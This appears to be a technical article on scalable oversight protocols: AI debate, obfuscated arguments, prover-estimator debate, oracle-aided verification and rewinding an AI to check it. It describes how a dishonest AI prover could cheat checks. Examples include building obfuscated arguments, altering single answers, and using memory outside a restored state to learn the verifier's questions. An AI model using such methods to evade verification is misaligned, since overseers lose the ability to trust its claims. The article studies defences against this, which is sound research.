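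People disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers oracles whose answers are partly random. Alice might state a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in some study of caffeine and learning. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters and checks whether about three quarters of them find one. The number of answers needed grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in the raters' answers can change the final result. For a fixed K, this number doesn't depend on T. But with K = 1, the published protocol already calls for about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, so the theorem shows how the number of answers scales but is little help in budgeting for raters.

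Another measure of the judge's effort is how much of the debate it must read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that reading O(log n) bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, where n is the length of the input. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on n.) In their method, the debaters argue about the judge's own calculation. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit the judge would have used to evaluate the debate, and Bob points to a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits.

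According to the paper, the judge needs to read around 20 bits when the input is a million bits long, which is close to the minimum for any function that depends on its whole input. By the paper's formula, a judge whose circuit has a trillion gates would read only 43 bits. However, this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how the count changes when the judge must also consult human values as an oracle.

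The 2023 theorem requires that Alice be able to write out an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case where she can't. A model may have learned from its entire training data a quick way to answer some question, while a justification that humans could follow would be about as long as that data, which is too long for any debater to write out.

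All these theorems also define the oracle's answers as correct, so they don't show whether debate improves real judges' judgements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. It found that human judges corrected their judgements but weaker AI judges didn't. This complicates training, because Irving and colleagues had suggested saving human time by having most debates judged by a model that predicts the human verdict.

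### When neither side can find the flaw

If Alice can't write out the whole argument, she can split it into large pieces and let Bob choose which one to break down further. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems this way, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

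A simple illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but whose factors nobody knows. To deny that it has prime factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that no factor is below X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could repeat the process with other values of X and factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the debate will probably move to a part of the argument that contains no error.

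Sum-check would not have this difficulty. Divisibility is an explicit computation, so a verifier could turn it into a polynomial and ask for the number of factors. The protocol's error bound means the verifier would almost certainly catch a prover who falsely answered "none", even if nobody ever found a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA argument would really fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. For the physics arguments, the judge had no similar fact to rely on. Honest arguments also grew long, and an error in any step could defeat them. Two honest arguments that they had worked out less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent confidence, a difference that a judge would have to detect reliably. They concluded that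 when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. These claims correspond to the complexity class MA, in which a claim has a short written proof that a randomized check can confirm. Theorists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

### Letting the sceptic be uncertain

In response, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice can't reliably say which way Bob is wrong, so she gains nothing by lying.

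The scoring also has to reward Alice for honesty. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a version in which the judge checks in each round whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier ones, and the stakes rise so steeply that each round can outweigh all previous rounds combined. If Bob denies a true claim, he must eventually either contradict himself or face the human judge's verdict at the end. An honest Alice who predicts the direction of his error collects the large reward for the round in which this happens.

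This works only if Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the main claim. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can give each step a probability of 99 per cent and the conclusion a probability of zero without contradicting himself, because exactly one step could be wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. He is then off by one percentage point on every step and completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish this proof from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. It therefore needs stability to accept correct arguments, but an honest Bob still wins on average against false arguments that are unstable.

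The July 2026 version of the paper reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She considered the original stability condition strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Irving agreed with her that more experiments were needed. When another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, the guarantee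 no longer holds. A supervisor who wants to use debate on the strongest available system would therefore need a second system about as capable, and a training process that makes it look for the first one's errors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some modelling assumption, and a majority decides. If the assumption actually lacks a majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know beforehand which ones, because if he picks at random from the papers she counts as supportive, he hits a misreported one with probability at least 1/4. If she claims a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could change the result, so the rules let Bob win by showing that her argument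 is too sensitive.

If this is repeated over five levels, with each claim split into 99 subclaims, Bob has a chance of at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, of reaching a false claim at the bottom. A few thousand runs of the debate are therefore likely to expose the lie, while a full search would cover about 9.5 billion claims. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable. But the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on whether it does.

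Li and colleagues also proved a limit on every debate protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. If even the best way of breaking down a claim is as sensitive as the two-thirds example at each of d levels, finding a flawed subclaim takes on the order of 4^d queries. Debate can therefore handle more delicate arguments efficiently only if its designers can assume something about the structure of human judgement.

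## Can one untrusted AI be checked without an honest opponent?

A supervisor who can't count on a second system to look for the first one's errors has only a single prover, and with oracles in general a single prover isn't enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that, with a random oracle, there are t-step computations that no verifier can check using a number of questions that grows more slowly than t.

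The obstacle is the same as in Chang and colleagues' odd-or-even question. A cheating prover changes one answer and does everything else honestly. If the computation involves a million questions and the verifier repeats a thousand of them, chosen at random, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the altered answer.

Cryptography doesn't help here, because this cheat takes no more work than an honest proof. The impossibility therefore holds even if soundness only has to protect against provers with limited computing power.

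### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gets around this result by restricting the computation or the oracle. The paper calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't change the computation's output.

Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the prover claims a false output. Any list of answers that leads to this output must be wrong in more than 1 per cent of its entries. The verifier can pick entries at random and put the same questions to the oracle. Each check finds a correct answer with probability below 0.99, so the probability that 688 checks all find correct answers is below 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.001. The verifier catches a wrong answer with probability at least 99.9 per cent, whether the list has a million entries or a trillion. If the computation tolerates only 0.1 per cent of wrong answers, this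 takes about 6,900 checks.

The verifier must also check that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. Getting from the answers to the output is now an ordinary computation, because the oracle's answers are part of its input. Methods such as GKR apply again, since the polynomial has to encode only the listed answers, not the oracle's answer to every possible question, so nobody has to ask an expert about the point (5, 10).

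### Holding the prover to its list

The prover has to settle on its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give correct answers for those entries. But the list is too long for the verifier to read.

In one solution, the prover uses a cryptographic hash function to make a short fingerprint of the list and sends it to the verifier. The prover then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output, and afterward reveals the entries the verifier picks. This works only if the prover can't find two lists with the same fingerprint.

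Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a method that uses no cryptography. If all the questions depend only on the input, the correct list is fixed, because each question has one correct answer. The verifier requests a few entries, checks the answers with the oracle, and uses GKR to confirm that these are the right questions. It then uses an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol that reads only a few places of a long input, to test whether the correct list is close to one that gives the claimed output. If the claim is false and the computation is robust, the correct list is not close to any such list.

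Checking gets harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. A contract review might ask which country's law applies and then ask about a rule in that country. A cheating prover could correctly answer a question that the review should never have reached. The verifier needs the earlier answers to find out which question was right, but a proof of proximity guarantees only that some list of answers close to the correct one leads to the prover's question. Even if the final output is robust, the choice of the next question may not be, since one changed answer can send the review to another country's law. Many nearby lists could then lead to different questions, and the prover could choose whichever suits it.

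The prover therefore starts by sending a checksum for each level of questions. If two different lists of answers are both close to a third, their checksums differ. Suppose there are seven yes-or-no answers, of which at most one may be wrong, numbered from 1 to 7 in binary. The checksum has three bits, one for each binary digit, and a bit is 1 if an odd number of the yes answers have a 1 in that digit. If only answers 001, 100 and 110 are yes, the checksum is 011. Changing answer 010 makes it 001, changing answer 101 makes it 110, and each of the other five possible changes gives a different checksum again. The three bits therefore identify one list among the original and the seven that differ from it by one answer, so the prover can't switch to another of them later.

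The table shows the resources required, leaving out logarithmic factors and the extra work for a smaller soundness error. The computation has an input of length n and a circuit of depth D, and makes ℓ oracle queries in d levels.

| Setting | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions depend only on the input | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D | No |
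| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD | No |
| Robust, with a hashed list | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant | Yes |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | Logarithmic | Yes |

With a million questions, depth 100 and ε = 1 per cent, the term εℓD is also a million, so the methods without cryptography may save the verifier little computing time. They still avoid most of the questions to the oracle, which matters more if each answer takes an expert an hour.

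### Why one question can be enough

The low-degree protocol requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial P that the verifier can query anywhere in the field, but it doesn't need robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial G, whose value at i is the i-th question, and to F(z) = P(G(z)), whose value at i is the answer.

Suppose P(x) = x² modulo 101, and the computation needs P(3) and P(7). Then G(z) = 4z − 1 and F(z) = 16z² − 8z + 1, which gives the answers 9 and 49. A prover who wants the second answer to be 50 could commit to 16z² − 7z instead. The verifier then draws a random point, say 5, and the prover has to reveal G(5) = 19 and the false polynomial's value there, 62 modulo 101. The verifier asks the oracle about 19, gets 58, and rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at z = 1, so a single random question is very likely to expose the wrong answer.

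A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the protocol doesn't apply directly to human experts. Chen, Kalai and Xi see the protocol as a step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, wanted a faster protocol for robust computations that uses no cryptography, partly because AI is bringing cryptographic assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. If those results hold, they also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

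Their protocol relies on the supervisor's control over the machine that runs the AI. The verifier can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The AI then has no memory of the earlier question.

The prover first works out the oracle's answers and every intermediate step of the computation. It encodes them as a string in an error-correcting code, in which any two valid strings differ in many places, but doesn't send the string. Whenever the verifier wants to read a symbol, it restores the prover to its state just after the encoding. Each reply can depend only on that state and the current question, so the replies to all possible questions form a fixed string, as if the prover had written it down beforehand.

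The verifier checks that this string encodes a computation with the claimed output. It then recovers a few randomly chosen oracle answers from the string and compares them with what the real oracle returns. In this step, the verifier adds up the requested entries with random weights and uses sum-check to reduce the claim about this total to a claim about the encoded string at one random point.

The verifier asks roughly 1/ε questions, and the honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output. For a general circuit, however, the verifier must first read the whole circuit in a preprocessing step, which is worthwhile only if the verifier reuses the circuit many times. Soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover has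 any memory outside the restored state. For example, an AI agent that could write to an outside file could use it after a rewind to learn what the verifier had already asked.

### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a classifier like the one in Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. Each circuit runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether the classifier assigns a given digit to most of them.

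They used the first 50 test images for which the smallest circuit accepted the correct digit and tolerated changes to at least an eighth of the answers. A few images had too few distinct views for the largest circuits. They ran the protocol once for each image and circuit size, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The table shows medians for some of the sizes, with times given as multiples of the time taken to evaluate the circuit directly.

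| Oracle gates | Verifier's questions | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁴ | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172× | 237× |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238.3 µs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 2²² | 76 | 953.1 µs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.51 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The number of questions hardly changes as the circuit grows, because the median circuit tolerates changes to about 30 per cent of the answers at every size. At the largest size, the verifier asks 840,000 times fewer questions than direct evaluation requires. Checking becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates. The experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table, which took about 0.23 nanoseconds per view. With a slower oracle, checking would become faster at a much smaller circuit size.

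However, as Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The prover becomes useful when a circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the circuits in this experiment do neither. The experiment therefore shows what resources the protocol needs, but not that realistic oversight tasks are robust. It also ignores the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a real model's state would have to be copied before every query. The verifier's time grows with the square root of the computation's length, which is faster than in the theorem.

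A second experiment, which had no oracle, replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system for computing many values of a hash function, with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest task, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock needs a large safety margin because, as with Sable, a cheating prover can retry in private. A rewound prover has only one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, so a smaller margin is enough.

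### Proofs that others can check later

Rewinding requires a live exchange, so an auditor who arrives later can't use it. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) construct short proofs that need no exchange. The prover can update these proofs as a computation continues, for instance during a long conversation with a user.

For robust computations, the verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that a deterministic public check can't replace the key if the public parameters are short and the verifier asks few questions, even for a simple majority vote.

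If the oracle digitally signs each answer, anyone can check the proof without asking the oracle anything. The computation doesn't have to be robust, because the prover can't alter a single answer without forging a signature. This suits databases better than scarce human experts, since the oracle has to give and sign every answer the computation uses. A signed answer can still be wrong, because the signature only shows who gave it.

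### Is human judgement robust enough?

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. If a task isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority.

This doesn't work well for the paper's opening example, a long contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose there are 100 passages, five experts judge each one, and all five reject the same passage. To hide the flaw, the prover has to alter only three of the 500 answers. For a 99.9 per cent chance of finding an altered one, the verifier would have to check 450 answers, far more than the 100 judgements needed to review each passage once. With eleven experts per passage, it would have to check about 750. A majority vote protects the result from one expert's mistake,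 but the verifier must still check many answers when a single passage decides the result. The verifier could instead ask the more robust question of what share of the passages is correct, but one disastrous clause would hardly affect the answer.

Taking a majority vote also helps only when the experts' errors are independent. If each of five experts is wrong on 10 per cent of the questions, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent. But if all five learned the same outdated rule, they will all make the same mistake, and adding experts with the same training won't help. Spot checks can't reveal such an error because they compare the prover's answers with the judgements of the same people, so a prover that repeats the mistake passes and one that corrects it may fail.

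All these protocols also need a description of the computation that specifies when to consult the oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to check an AI on a task that nobody knows how to describe in this way.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

In these protocols, an algorithm does the checking and human judgements define what is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead make the verifier a person, who may make mistakes when checking. In one of their examples, a conference organizer tests a language model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule violates at least one of the J requirements, each correctly executed check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J.

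For each task, their theorems need a bound on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the reviewer carries out the check incorrectly. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose a correct check exposes a false claim half the time, and the reviewer gets 2 per cent of checks wrong. A false claim then passes all eight of eight checks with probability at most 0.52⁸, about 0.5 per cent. But a true claim may pass them all with a probability of only 0.98⁸, about 85 per cent, even if the AI answers every question well.

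With 688 checks, even a 1 per cent error rate would lead the reviewer to reject 99.9 per cent of true claims, if every mistake made a correct answer look wrong and one failed check meant rejection. The protocol would have to allow some failed checks, and the reviewer would then need more checks to tell their own mistakes from the prover's lies.

Smaller checks may be easier to get right. In a calculation by Zhang and colleagues, five small random checks of a matrix product meet both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. But they assumed the difficulty of each task, and their simulations used language models in place of human reviewers. They also cite less encouraging experiments with people by Saunders and colleagues (2020), in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts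 on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.
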